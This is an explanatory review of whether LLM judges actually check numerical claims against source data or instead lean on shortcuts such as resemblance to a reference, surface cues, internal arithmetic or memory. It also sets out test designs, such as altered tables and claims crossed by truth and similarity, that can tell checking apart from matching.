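# Do LLM Judges Verify Numerical Claims or Match Surface Patterns?

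## What checking a number involves, and what a judge could do instead

An LLM judge is a large language model used to assess text, usually text written by another language model. Companies and researchers use LLM judges to grade chatbot answers, compare two versions of a system, and stop bad output before it reaches a reader, because human graders are expensive and too slow for the volume of machine-written text. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave the practice its usual name, LLM-as-a-judge, and found that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, agreed with human raters more than 80% of the time, about as often as the raters agreed with each other. But the raters were choosing which chat answer they preferred, which a reader can do for good reasons without checking a single figure. Much of what judges now grade depends on its figures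 being correct, such as a description of a chart, a paragraph on a company's results, or a politician's claim about unemployment.

An LLM judge usually scores one candidate (the text under assessment) by itself, ranks several against each other, or accepts or rejects a single claim. In the survey *LLMs-as-Judges*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2024) call scoring "pointwise" and ranking "pairwise" for two candidates or "listwise" for a whole list. Accepting or rejecting a claim amounts to a pointwise score with only two values. Scoring and ranking can give conflicting results. For example, a judge may give one summary a 5 and another a 4, then prefer the lower-scoring one when it sees both together. The form also affects how much help the judge gets when checking numbers. A judge that ranks three explanations of a sales chart can sometimes pick the right one by noticing that the other two look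 odd, whereas a judge given a single claim can compare it only with the data.

That assumes the judge has the source data, but often it has a reference instead. A reference is an answer, such as a summary or solution, that someone has already accepted as good. Source data are the table, time series, filing or document that the candidate has to agree with. The literature tends to blur this distinction. Li and colleagues, for instance, classify judging against the source as "reference-free" evaluation, alongside judging a text's fluency. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) describes the reference as a target for assessing correctness, coverage and fidelity, which seems reasonable for a question with one right answer.

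Giving the judge a correct reference works less well for texts that have many acceptable versions. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested this on news summaries, using balanced accuracy, on which guessing scores 0.5. A judge that saw a correct reference summary but not the article scored 0.552, and a judge that saw neither scored 0.565. This is probably because the judge can't use the reference to check a figure that its writer chose to leave out.

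### Checking one percentage

Take a small table of quarterly sales.

| Quarter | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 100 | 120 | 90 | 150 |

To verify the candidate claim "sales rose 66.7% from the third quarter to the fourth", a judge has to complete several steps, any of which can go wrong. It locates the two values, 90 and 150, and computes the change relative to the starting value, (150 − 90)/90, which is 66.67% to two decimals. It then compares this result with the claimed 66.7%, attributes the gap of about 0.03 percentage points to rounding, and returns the verdict "true".

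Even with only four cells, a judge can locate the wrong one. If it starts from the second quarter by mistake, it gets a rise of 25%, and from the first quarter 50%, so a slip of one column is enough to make it reject a true claim. Real tables have dozens of similar rows and columns. *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures how often models cite the wrong cell or skip a row they need. Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, did so in 33.57% of its responses to questions about financial reports. The best model tested, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, did so in 5.71% of its responses to a more general set of table questions. These are small models, so we can infer little about the largest ones from these rates. A more durable finding is that when Qwen3-8B decided whether a table supported a scientific claim, 65.57% of the responses that misread or omitted something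 still gave the right label. With only two labels to choose from, a misreading often doesn't change the answer, so a correct verdict is weak evidence even that the judge read the right cells.

A judge can also get the calculation wrong, for example by dividing by the later value (60/150, or 40%) or by forgetting to subtract (150/90, or 166.7%). *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026) lists arithmetic as a separate type of failure for mathematical claims, in which a small verifier model got the structure of the problem right but the calculation wrong. Looking up a value and calculating with it may be quite different abilities. *FinVerBench* (Panda, 2026), a benchmark of financial statements, cites an earlier test on which top models fell from 95.6% accuracy on simple lookups to nearly zero on calculations with several variables.

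A judge may also skip the calculation because it already has a finished answer to read. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 ten maths questions, showing the candidate answers in both orders, and it judged an incorrect answer to be correct in 14 of 20 trials. GPT-4 could solve at least some of these problems when asked separately. Telling it to reason step by step reduced the failures to 6, and supplying a reference solution reduced them to 3. The sample is tiny and the model is old. But they describe the judge as being misled by the candidate's answer, and being better at maths would not automatically prevent that.

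Comparing a claimed number with the correct one requires choosing a tolerance. Suppose the correct value is about 66.67%. A claim of 66.7% normally covers anything from 66.65% up to 66.75%, so it passes, while a claim of 66.6% fails. If the claim were "about two-thirds", a reasonable judge would allow more room. A tolerance of zero would reject every rounded figure, while a relative tolerance of 5% would accept anything from about 63.3% to 70%. Language models do not necessarily apply any fixed rule. *NumPert* (2025), a study of altered numbers in fact-checked claims, found that several models did better on approximate values than on exact ones, and that many dismissed negative numbers as typos. A judge that did this could accept "sales changed by −66.7%", even though the claim is badly wrong.

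A judge that writes its reasoning in prose can compare the numbers correctly and still give the wrong verdict, because nothing forces its label to match its reasoning. A program can prevent this. In *From Tables to Quantified Statements*, Eida, Anand and colleagues (2026) had language models write short programs to test statements such as "most people over 70 are retired" against a table. Each program returns true or false with a brief justification. In the example they print, a single computed value determines both, so the two cannot disagree.

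### Four shortcuts to the same verdict

A judge that does none of this can still accept the claim about the fourth quarter, and be right to.

A judge might accept a claim because it resembles a reference. Suppose the reference is "Sales grew by 66.7% in the final quarter". The false claim "Sales grew by 76.6% in the final quarter" differs from it only in the order of three digits, while the true claim "The last three months brought in two-thirds more than the three before" shares hardly any words with it. A judge that relies on resemblance will tend to get both wrong. Matching against the source data has a similar weakness. *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* found what it calls lexical overlap bias in its small verifier, which accepted some claims because they shared words with the document. In experiments by Eida and colleagues, the statements Llama 3.1 8B wrote about tables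 referred only to things in the tables, but just 48.7% of them were true. Finding every name and value in the source is therefore only weak evidence that a claim is true.

Surface cues are features of wording or format that happen to go with the right label. *OffsetBias* (2024) describes a "concreteness bias", in which judges give more credit to responses with specific details, including numerical values, and *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) still tests for it. A judge with this bias could prefer "71.43%" to "about two-thirds" even when only the vaguer phrase fits the table. Cues can also come from outside the response. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) attached made-up dates to pairs of answers to factual questions. GPT-4o chose an answer 30 percentage points more often when it was labelled 2025 and its rival 1950 than when the dates were swapped,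 and it never mentioned the dates in its explanations. Surface cues can raise a judge's score as easily as lower it. If the people who build a test set tend to write false claims with more decimals than true ones, a judge can score well by counting decimals.

Some claims contain enough numbers for a judge to check their internal consistency without opening the table. For example, "Sales rose 66.7%, from 90 to 150" is arithmetically consistent, but it would still be false if the table had 95 for the third quarter. Because this shortcut involves real calculation, it can look much like verification. It is legitimate when internal consistency is the whole task, as in Panda's benchmark, where models judge whether a company's balance sheet, income statement and cash flow statement agree. Even there, a wrong revenue figure would pass if it were carried consistently through all three statements.

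Finally, the judge may rely on memory. This can't help with the table above, because no real company has those sales, but it can help with claims about large public companies. *Profit Mirage* (2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Grok-3 on market history from January 2022 to June 2023. The models averaged 85.37% on questions about prices, such as Nvidia's closing price on a particular day. A judge with such recall can catch some false claims without seeing any data. It has difficulty when the data and its memory disagree, for example after a company restates its accounts.

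In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) created such disagreements by replacing the reference answers to quiz-style questions with wrong ones and telling judges to grade against them. On science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, often because it rejected answers that matched the new reference. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four question sets. The swaps mostly involved names and terms, and they changed reference answers, whereas a numerical check would involve source data, so the size of these drops may not carry over. The gap between the two models suggests that this shortcut is becoming less of a problem.

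Sivalingam and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that it was unclear whether LLM judges reason from the data or replicate the similarity patterns of simpler metrics that use no language model. The remark appears in the related-work section of the first version of their paper on explanations of time series (sequences of values over time, like the quarterly sales). In their own experiments, models recognised correct explanations more reliably than they wrote them. This makes the question more pressing, because a model that cannot produce a figure may have some other way of recognising it. The two options they describe are also a little too narrow, since a judge could ignore similarity and still rely on format, the claim's internal arithmetic or memory instead of the data.

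### Counting a judge's mistakes

Researchers test a judge by giving it claims they already know to be right or wrong and counting the ones it flags as wrong. For example, they could use 200 claims, 20 of them wrong, to compare an ordinary judge with one that accepts every claim and one that flags every claim.

| | Ordinary judge | Accepts everything | Flags everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims flagged (of 20) | 15 | 0 | 20 |
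| Right claims flagged (of 180) | 18 | 0 | 180 |
| Recall | 0.75 | 0 | 1.00 |
| False positive rate | 0.10 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.825 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Plain accuracy | 0.885 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

Recall is the share of wrong claims that the judge flags, which is 15/20 for the ordinary judge. The false positive rate is the share of right claims that it flags, here 18/180. Balanced accuracy is the mean of recall and the share of right claims that the judge leaves alone, so for the ordinary judge it is (0.75 + 0.90)/2 = 0.825. The judge that accepts everything scores higher than the ordinary judge on plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, because errors are rare in this set.

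The same thing happens with less extreme judges. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, compare two judges on 1,000 chatbot responses, of which 8.3% broke a safety rule. One judge caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the harmless responses, and the other caught 57% and cleared 92%. The second judge scores higher on plain accuracy, 0.90 to 0.85, but the first scores higher on balanced accuracy, 0.81 to 0.75. They argue for balanced accuracy because it does not shift with the proportion of violations in the test set.

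Balanced accuracy does not show whether a judge's mistakes are missed errors or false alarms. A judge that misses half the errors and never raises a false alarm scores 0.75, and so does one that catches every error and flags half of the clean claims. Even when a judge's false positive rate looks modest, most of its alarms can be false. The ordinary judge in the table raises 33 alarms, and 18 of them are false. In nine of the fourteen complete runs that Panda reports, models working from a checklist of accounting relationships flagged between 95% and 100% of the error-free financial statements. A judge with a false positive rate that high cannot score above 0.525, even if it catches every error.

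## Whether judge scores follow text similarity

Researchers scored machine-written text by its similarity to a reference long before they had LLM judges, and many still do. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026), which examines automatic ways of grading answers, uses an LLM judge alongside six older metrics, five of which measure overlap or similarity. Such metrics handle numbers badly, so a judge that only reproduced their scores would also check numbers badly, and it would cost more to run.

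### The metrics and a wrong revenue figure

ROUGE and BLEU count shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. ROUGE-1 counts single words. If the candidate has c words, the reference has r words, and m of them match, then

ROUGE-1 F1 = 2m / (c + r).

ROUGE-2 does the same with pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. BLEU takes the shares p₁ to p₄ of the candidate's runs of one, two, three and four words that also occur in the reference, and combines them as

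BLEU = B × (p₁p₂p₃p₄)^(1/4),

where B is below 1 for candidates shorter than the reference and equals 1 otherwise.

Suppose the reference is "Revenue rose 5.7% to $420 million in 2024". A candidate that only changes $420 to $240 shares seven of its eight words with the reference, so its ROUGE-1 F1 is 14/16, or 0.875. The candidate "Sales grew from $397.4 million to $420 million over the year" is correct, since a rise from 397.4 to 420 is 5.7%. But it shares only "to", "$420" and one "million" with the reference, so its F1 is 6/19, or about 0.32.

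| | $420 changed to $240 (false) | Paraphrase (true) |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 F1 | 0.875 | 0.316 |
| ROUGE-2 F1 | 0.714 | 0.235 |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.875 | 0.316 |
| BLEU | 0.500 | 0 |

These values count anything between two spaces as a word, and software that separates symbols from words gives slightly different values. The paraphrase gets a BLEU score of zero because it shares no four-word sequence with the reference. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) describes earlier work that counted an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L score exceeded 0.3. Both sentences would pass that test, though the true one only barely. The problem gets worse with length, since a 100-word summary that copies the reference except for one wrong figure has a ROUGE-1 score of 0.99.

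Embeddings avoid the need for identical words. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, and the similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their vectors u and v, u·v / (|u||v|), which is 1 when they point the same way. This should help with the paraphrase, but it does little to tell different figures apart. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 embedding models on questions such as who owns over 15% of a company. The model had to place the question closer to a sentence giving an investor a 20% stake than to the same sentence with 5%. The average accuracy was 54%, where guessing gives 50%. The best model reached 74% on numbers like 0.8, but the average on four-digit integers was exactly 50%.

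BERTScore also uses embeddings, but it works token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). For each of the m tokens in one text, it finds the most similar token in the other and averages the results:

(1/m) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ).

BERTScore matches tokens between two sentences in both directions and combines the two averages. In an example from *FinNuE* (Huang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), "Revenue increased by 4%" scored as more similar to the same sentence with 40% (0.976) than to the one with 3.56% (0.964). They attribute this to the tokenizer, which splits 3.56 into three pieces, and to the matching step, which pairs 4 with 40.

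BERTScore is somewhat sensitive to the size of a numerical error. When Huang and colleagues made several versions of one sentence with randomly changed numbers, it scored the version with the closest number above the one with the farthest 92% of the time. But when they compared pairs drawn from different sentences, using rule-based changes such as shifted digits, it gave the pair with the smaller numerical gap the higher score only 48% of the time. A user can therefore infer almost nothing from a BERTScore of 0.97 about how wrong a figure is. A version of the underlying model with extra training on financial text did no better.

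*From Issues to Insights* (Pöttgen, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) replaced all these metrics with an 8-billion-parameter LLM judge for grading explanations of a messaging program, partly because the metrics missed errors such as a 500MB file limit in place of 50MB. Those misses are a good reason to distrust the metrics, but they don't establish that the judge catches the same errors.

### Why a correlation proves little

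One obvious test is to correlate a judge's scores with a text similarity metric. In *From Small to Large*, a study of medical question answering, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) had a model reconstruct questions from their answer choices, then had Claude Sonnet 5 judge whether each reconstruction matched the original. The verdicts followed text similarity. Nananukul and Kejriwal treat this as a point in the judge's favour, though someone who shared the worry of Sivalingam and colleagues could see it as a weakness.

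The pattern fits both readings because good answers tend to resemble good references. A judge that assessed quality well without consulting the reference would still, on average, give higher scores to answers that resemble it. Nananukul and Kejriwal also ran a control in which the judge accepted 119 of 120 paraphrases and rejected all 156 random mismatches. This rules out a careless judge, but a judge that measured only similarity of meaning could produce the same result. None of this material tests how judges handle numerical claims.

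A negative correlation is no easier to interpret. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind to the Human Touch*, had nine fairly small models choose between a human-written and a machine-written summary of the same article. For nearly all of them, the preference for the machine's version grew as its overlap with the human one fell. When two summaries are nearly the same, there is little to prefer, and the judges' choices in those cases often depended on which summary came first. The prompt also didn't say which summary was human, so the trend may not reflect a dislike of the reference. This study doesn't test numbers either.

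A correlation with text overlap does not by itself show that a judge is counting words, because human graders' marks can correlate with overlap too. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) provides a comparison for exam answers in German law. Its judge, GPT-5.4-mini, marked each solution out of 100 with an expert's reference solution in its prompt. Across 180 solutions by 12 models, the judge's marks correlated at 0.69 with ROUGE and 0.58 with BLEU, but only 0.28 with embedding similarity. Human reviewers marked 45 solutions, three reviewers to each, without knowing who or what had written them. Their average marks correlated at 0.70 with BLEU and 0.68 with ROUGE. German law students learn to write in a fixed format and cite the same statutes, so a good solution will share many phrases with the reference.

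They then ran a residual test, subtracting the average human mark from the judge's mark for each of the 45 solutions and correlating the difference with overlap. The difference fell as overlap rose, with correlations of −0.54 for BLEU, −0.44 for ROUGE and −0.43 for METEOR, another overlap metric. It would have risen if the judge had given more credit for resemblance than humans did. They conclude that the judge under-rewards overlap relative to human graders.

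There is a duller explanation for a negative result. Suppose humans give a high-overlap solution 80 and a low-overlap one 40, while the judge gives them 74 and 46. The differences are −6 and +6, so they fall as overlap rises, even though the judge and the humans agree on which solution is better. The judge may simply avoid extreme marks. In general, the residual correlation is negative whenever

r(J,O) × s(J) < r(H,O) × s(H),

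where J is the judge's mark, H the human mark, O the overlap, r a correlation and s a standard deviation. Suppose judge and human marks both correlate with overlap at 0.70, and with each other at 0.76, the figure Nagl and colleagues report. If the judge's marks had 60% of the spread of the human ones, the residual correlation would be −0.42 without any difference in how closely the two follow overlap.

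Plain correlations, which don't depend on spread, give their conclusion some support. On solutions written by people, the judge's marks correlated with BLEU at 0.35 when the writers had worked without AI and at 0.27 when they had used it. Human reviewers' marks correlated with BLEU at 0.70 on 30 such solutions. The samples differ and the second is small, so we can't safely conclude that the judge's marks follow overlap less closely than people's do, but it seems unlikely that they follow it much more closely. However, the human reviewers used the same reference-based rubric, so the test can't detect a reliance on the reference that they and the judge share. Scoring these legal answers also doesn't depend on being able to check a figure.

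### Where judges and metrics disagree

Individual disagreements between a judge and a similarity metric are more informative. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025), a judge and an embedding metric both scored guesses at a hidden topic. For the topic "Oracle of Delphi", the guess "Pythia" (the title of the priestess there) got 5 from the judge and 2.73 from the metric. For "Expanding Brain", the guess "Expanding Brain Cells" got 2 from the judge and 4.48 from the metric. These examples are among the largest disagreements in the study, so they show that a judge's scores can differ from text similarity but not how often they do, and neither example involves a numerical claim.

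Of the studies that compare judges with these metrics, *Pass or Fail* (Kyriazi, Kasoura and Prokopidis, 2026) has the answers that most often depend on figures. It used Google's Gemma 3 27B to mark open answers to Greek school examination questions in subjects including mathematics, physics and economics. In one problem, two children, Orpheus and Hypatia, have 27 candies between them. Orpheus gives Hypatia some, which doubles her total and leaves him with three more than she has. Asked how many each had at first, Llama 3.1 8B answered 15 for Orpheus and 12 for Hypatia. The correct answer is 21 and 6. BERTScore gave the wrong answer about 0.70, and the judge gave it 0.

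The judge was right to reject the answer, but its explanation, that 15 and 12 satisfy none of the problem's conditions, is wrong. They add up to 27 and differ by three, because they are the numbers of candies after the gift. So the judge probably didn't work through the problem, at least not in a way that its explanation reflects. It also didn't simply look for matching numbers, because it would have found both 15 and 12 in an intermediate step of the reference solution. It may have compared the answer with the last line of the reference, which would be enough to reject it.

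The averages differ just as sharply. On open questions from the Greek university entrance exams, the BERTScore averages for all four models fell between 64% and 67%, with Qwen3-32B last. The judge's averages ranged from 31% for Llama to 75% for Qwen. Multiple-choice questions from the same exams provide an independent check because they can be marked without a judge or a similarity metric. Llama came last on these with 49% and Qwen came second with 66%, which fits the judge's ranking much better than BERTScore's. However, Kyriazi and colleagues did not systematically alter any figures, so their averages reflect every kind of mistake, not just wrong numbers.

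String overlap works much better when the answers are names. For *CUS-QA*, Libovický, Helcl and colleagues (2025) collected questions about Czechia, Slovakia and Ukraine from native speakers and had people grade several models' answers. On text questions, the ranking of models by chrF, which counts shared runs of characters, had an average correlation of 0.87 with the human ranking, compared with 0.83 for ROUGE-L, 0.73 for BLEU and 0.95 for an LLM judge. They attribute the metrics' success to the many names in the answers. If the answer is "Karel Kryl", a Czech singer, a correct reply almost has to contain that name and a wrong one rarely will. Only 7% to 11% of the text items contained a date or year, so this barely tests numerical answers. String matching would probably also work for answers consisting of a single year, but in the revenue example the wrong figure sits among seven correct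 words, so the overlap stays high.

The metrics' advantage shrinks when marking a single answer. There the judge's verdicts correlated with human ones at 0.79, against 0.59 for chrF and 0.48 for ROUGE-L. Nagl and colleagues found a similar contrast on their largest set of exams, where BERTScore ranked the 12 models almost exactly as the judge did (0.97) but correlated with the judge's marks for individual solutions at only 0.37. Errors unrelated to which model wrote the answer tend to cancel out in an average, but that doesn't help someone check whether a single revenue figure is right.

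In the legal, Greek and Central European studies, the judge always had a reference answer to compare with. These studies therefore don't show how a judge would use source data, or what would change if it had both source data and a reference answer.

### What moves a judge that scores similarity

In *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks*, Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues (2026) explicitly asked seven models to score the similarity of paired documents from 0 to 100. The documents in each pair were identical except for one sentence, which the researchers altered by inserting "not", swapping "and" with "or", or replacing a name. They placed up to nine sentences before it and up to nine after it, taken from either the same Wikipedia article or an unrelated one. Varying the model, the type of alteration, the source of the surrounding text and the number of sentences before and after gave 4,200 combinations,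 with at least 100 documents for each.

All seven models penalised negation most, followed by changed names and then swapped conjunctions. Judges that followed word overlap would have penalised negation least, because inserting "not" into a 20-word sentence leaves every original word in place and ROUGE-1 at 0.98, whereas replacing one word lowers it to 0.95. When the models compared a single sentence with its negation, their average scores ranged from 18 (GPT-4o and Gemma 4) to 52 (GPT-5.6 Sol, from OpenAI).

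The surrounding text also affected scores, and word counts cannot explain this effect. When the neighbouring sentences came from an unrelated article, scores were higher in 19 of 21 combinations of model and alteration, by up to 9.7 points. The researchers suggest that related sentences give the altered one something to contradict. GPT-4o and Gemma also gave lower scores, by up to 5 or 6 points, when the change came early in the document. In documents with their original context, position changed the other models' scores by about a point at most.

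The judges did behave like overlap metrics in one respect, though, because a single altered sentence lowered the score less in longer documents. If a judge scored the share of unaltered sentences, a 19-sentence document with one change would get about 95. For documents of 15 to 19 sentences with one negated, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 99% of pairs a score of 90 or more, while GPT-4o did so for 16%. Neither model is wrong, because one reversed sentence among nineteen may well be a small difference in overall meaning. But a judge asked about similarity would treat one false revenue figure in a 19-sentence company report in much the same way, and the newer model could be the one that gives that report a high score.

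That last step is an extrapolation, because Aksoy and colleagues never altered a number. Changing a number is perhaps most like changing a name, since both alter one detail and leave the rest of the sentence intact. The researchers also acknowledge that their design cannot show whether judges understand a negated sentence or just treat an inserted "not" as a major change. A judge could react to a changed digit in the same superficial way, and penalise 66.7% because the reference has 66.67%. Distinguishing understanding from surface matching requires test items in which the false answer is more similar to the reference than the true one, as in the two revenue sentences.

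The wording of the prompt strongly affected the scores. With the original prompt, Gemma gave documents containing a negated sentence an average score of 81. Removing the descriptions of what each score range meant raised the average to 91, and a rubric that stressed equivalence instead of shared topics lowered it to 64. In another version, Gemma broke each document down into short statements of fact, and a program measured how many statements the two documents shared. Identical documents averaged only 58 in this version, because Gemma often extracted different statements from the same text each time.

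These shifts are large enough to reverse a verdict. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* describes a grading method in which a model rates an answer's consistency with the reference from 0 to 100, and scores above 70 count as correct. At that threshold, the average document with a negated sentence would pass under Gemma's original prompt and fail under the equivalence rubric.

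## How a test can tell checking from matching

A judge's accuracy on an ordinary test set doesn't show whether it checked the numbers. Researchers ran into the same problem years ago in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. Checking a claim against a table is nearly the same task, with the data as the premise and the claim as the hypothesis. Most of the methods used there also apply here.

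### Guessing without the evidence

The simplest method is to hide the premise. A classifier that reads only hypotheses should do no better than always choosing the most common label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained one on SNLI, a popular dataset, and it got 67% right, about twice the 34% expected from always choosing the most common label. The crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses had left cues, such as using "nobody" and "no" in contradictions and often replacing an exact number with "some" or "at least" when they wanted a true statement.

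In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) found exploitable cues in six of ten datasets. On one of them, their hypothesis-only model scored 86.6%, while the best published system that also read the premise scored 80.6%.

These results show that a model could ignore the premise, but not that models at the time did. Gururangan and colleagues found only suggestive evidence that they did. The best model they tested got 93% of the SNLI examples that the hypothesis-only classifier had solved and 73% of the rest, but the rest may be harder. *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022) tested this directly by editing the premise so that the correct label changed, and found that models with access to the premise did use it.

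A dataset may still contain shortcuts even if a hypothesis-only classifier fails on it. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) put one code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis, so that only the combination determined the label. A hypothesis-only classifier couldn't use the code words, but a model that saw both could get every answer right without understanding a sentence.

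Hiding the evidence is still a worthwhile first check, because software leaves cues too. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found such cues in hypotheses written by language models. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) found stronger cues in a benchmark where judges must locate an error deliberately inserted into an AI agent's log. A basic word classifier that read each step in isolation found the faulty step in all 311 logs, while GPT-4.1, which read whole logs, found it in 58.8%.

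Xu and Gao also trained two small models on the benchmark's labels. Both scored above 99%, then lost between 31 and 99 points when the researchers added ordinary reasoning after the faulty step, because the models had learned that the reasoning stopped at the error. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, without that training, lost at most 9 points from the same change. General-purpose judges have had less opportunity to learn a particular test's quirks, so this is mainly a concern for judges fine-tuned on artificially inserted errors.

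### Word overlap and altered tables

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) tests whether models use the shortcut of assuming that a premise implies any sentence built from its words. For the sentence "The actor paid the judge", this shortcut gives the right answer if the premise is "The judge was paid by the actor", but the wrong answer if it is "The actor was paid by the judge". The paper's test set, HANS, has equal numbers of both kinds of example.

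Four models, including Google's BERT, were almost always right on examples where the shortcut worked. On examples where it failed, they mostly scored below 10%, while guessing would score 50%. Crowd workers scored 75% where the shortcut worked and 77% where it failed, so difficulty can't explain the models' gap. Most of the models did well after further training on similar examples, which suggests that their original training data had rewarded the shortcut. These models were tiny by current standards, so their scores are weak evidence about a judge in use today.

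In *Is My Model Using the Right Evidence?* (2021), the closest precedent for numerical judging, Gupta, Bhat and colleagues tested a RoBERTa-based model on claims about Wikipedia's fact boxes. The model scored about 75% on the standard test. They then deleted the rows each claim depended on, which made "neutral" the only correct answer. The model did not switch to "neutral" for 76% of the claims it had marked supported and 79% of those it had marked contradicted.

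Gupta and colleagues also had annotators rewrite tables so that the right answer reversed. The main model's accuracy on supported and contradicted claims fell from 72% to 44%, worse than guessing. To find out why, they looked at cases where it was right about the original table but wrong about the altered one. In 33% of all altered examples, the main model made this error and a hypothesis-only model had also solved the original, so wording cues could explain the main model's first success. In another 12%, the main model made the same error but the hypothesis-only model had failed on the original. Gupta and colleagues suspect that the main model remembered those facts from Wikipedia.

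### Crossing truth with similarity

HANS works because it separates the right answer from the answer a shortcut gives, which are usually the same. A test of numerical claims can do this too, by including true and false versions at each level of similarity to a reference. Here the reference is "Sales grew by 66.7% in the final quarter".

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the reference | Sales rose by 66.7% in the final quarter | Sales grew by 76.6% in the final quarter |
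| Far from the reference | The last three months brought in two-thirds more than the three before | The last three months brought in three-quarters more than the three before |

Both sentences in the top row have a ROUGE-1 score of 0.875, and both in the bottom row score 0.20. Word overlap therefore does not indicate which claims are true.

Suppose a judge accepts 95% of true claims that are close to the reference and 60% of true claims that are far from it, but 50% of false claims that are close and 5% of false claims that are far. The effect of truth is the average acceptance rate for true claims minus the average for false ones, or 77.5 − 27.5 = 50 points. The effect of similarity is the average for close claims minus the average for far ones, or 72.5 − 32.5 = 40 points. A pure verifier would have a truth effect of 100 points and a similarity effect of 0, and a pure matcher would have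 the reverse, so this judge does some of both.

An ordinary test set could hide that completely, because most of its claims would be either true and close or false and far. The same judge looks excellent on those claims, accepting 95% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones.

### Five changes to one claim

The crossed design controls only for similarity, so a judge could still pass it by checking a claim's internal arithmetic or remembering the right figures. A test needs several kinds of change to separate all of these strategies.

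Take the quarterly sales of 100, 120, 90 and 150, and the claim "Sales rose 66.7% from the third quarter to the fourth, from 90 to 150". Suppose that the reference is this same sentence, and that the company is a real one whose results the judge may have seen in training. A tester can then do five things:

1. Reword the claim, for example as "Fourth-quarter sales of 150 were two-thirds above the previous quarter's 90".
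2. Change 66.7% to 76.6%.
3. Make the claim false but self-consistent: "from 100 to 150, a 50% rise".
4. Leave the claim alone and change the third-quarter figure in the data from 90 to 95, which makes the true rise 57.9%.
5. Remove the data.

| Change | Verifier | Similarity matcher | Internal-consistency checker | Judge relying on memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
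| Claim reworded | Accepts | May reject | Accepts | Accepts |
| Number in claim changed | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| False but self-consistent | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| Data changed | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| Data removed | No verdict | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |

Changing a number in the claim, the obvious test, exposes only the similarity matcher here. The self-consistent falsehood also exposes the consistency checker. Changing the data exposes all three shortcuts, because the claim's text stays the same while the correct verdict reverses. Any rule that uses only the claim, the reference or remembered facts must return the same verdict both times, so it gets one right and one wrong, even if it relies on a cue nobody has thought of.

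Removing the data also separates the verifier from the rest, but the result is harder to interpret. A judge that can answer only "true" or "false" has to guess, so accepting a claim without a table doesn't show that it would ignore a table it was given. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, add that a model may behave oddly because an incomplete input is unfamiliar. They instead replace the premise with one from another example and count how often the verdict changes. With this test, they found that GPT-3's verdicts depended less on the premise as they gave it more worked examples, even though its accuracy improved.

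*Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (Schuster, Shah and colleagues, 2019) tested fact-checking models by changing the evidence while keeping the claim the same. In FEVER, a large set of claims checked against Wikipedia, a model that read only the claims got 61.7% of the labels right, compared with 33.3% for always giving the same label. One reason was that 83% of the training claims containing "did not" were false. The paper introduced new claims and evidence so that every claim was true with one text and false with another. The leading system's accuracy fell from 81.8% to 58.7%, where guessing gives 50%.

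Their symmetric design also protects against cues in the evidence. In the sales example, one table would give third-quarter sales as 90 and the other as 100, and the two claims would give the rise as 50% and 66.7%. The 50% claim is true only with the first table and the 66.7% claim only with the second, so neither the claim nor the table alone predicts the label.

The data still need careful editing. Changing 90 to 95 removes 90 from the table, so a judge that only searches for the claim's numbers would reject the claim without calculating anything. If the table has an annual total, the quarterly figures also no longer add up to it. Swapping the first-quarter and third-quarter figures avoids both problems. The quarterly figures are then 90, 120, 100 and 150, with the same numbers and the same total, but the rise from the third quarter to the fourth is 50%, so the claim is false. Swapping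 the first and second quarters makes a good control because it is the same kind of edit but leaves the claim true.

Evidence also changes naturally. *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (2020) describes VitaminC, a dataset motivated by revisions to Wikipedia. It pairs a claim with two nearly identical texts, one that supports the claim and one that contradicts it. Similar pairs for numerical claims could come from restated financial accounts and revised economic statistics.

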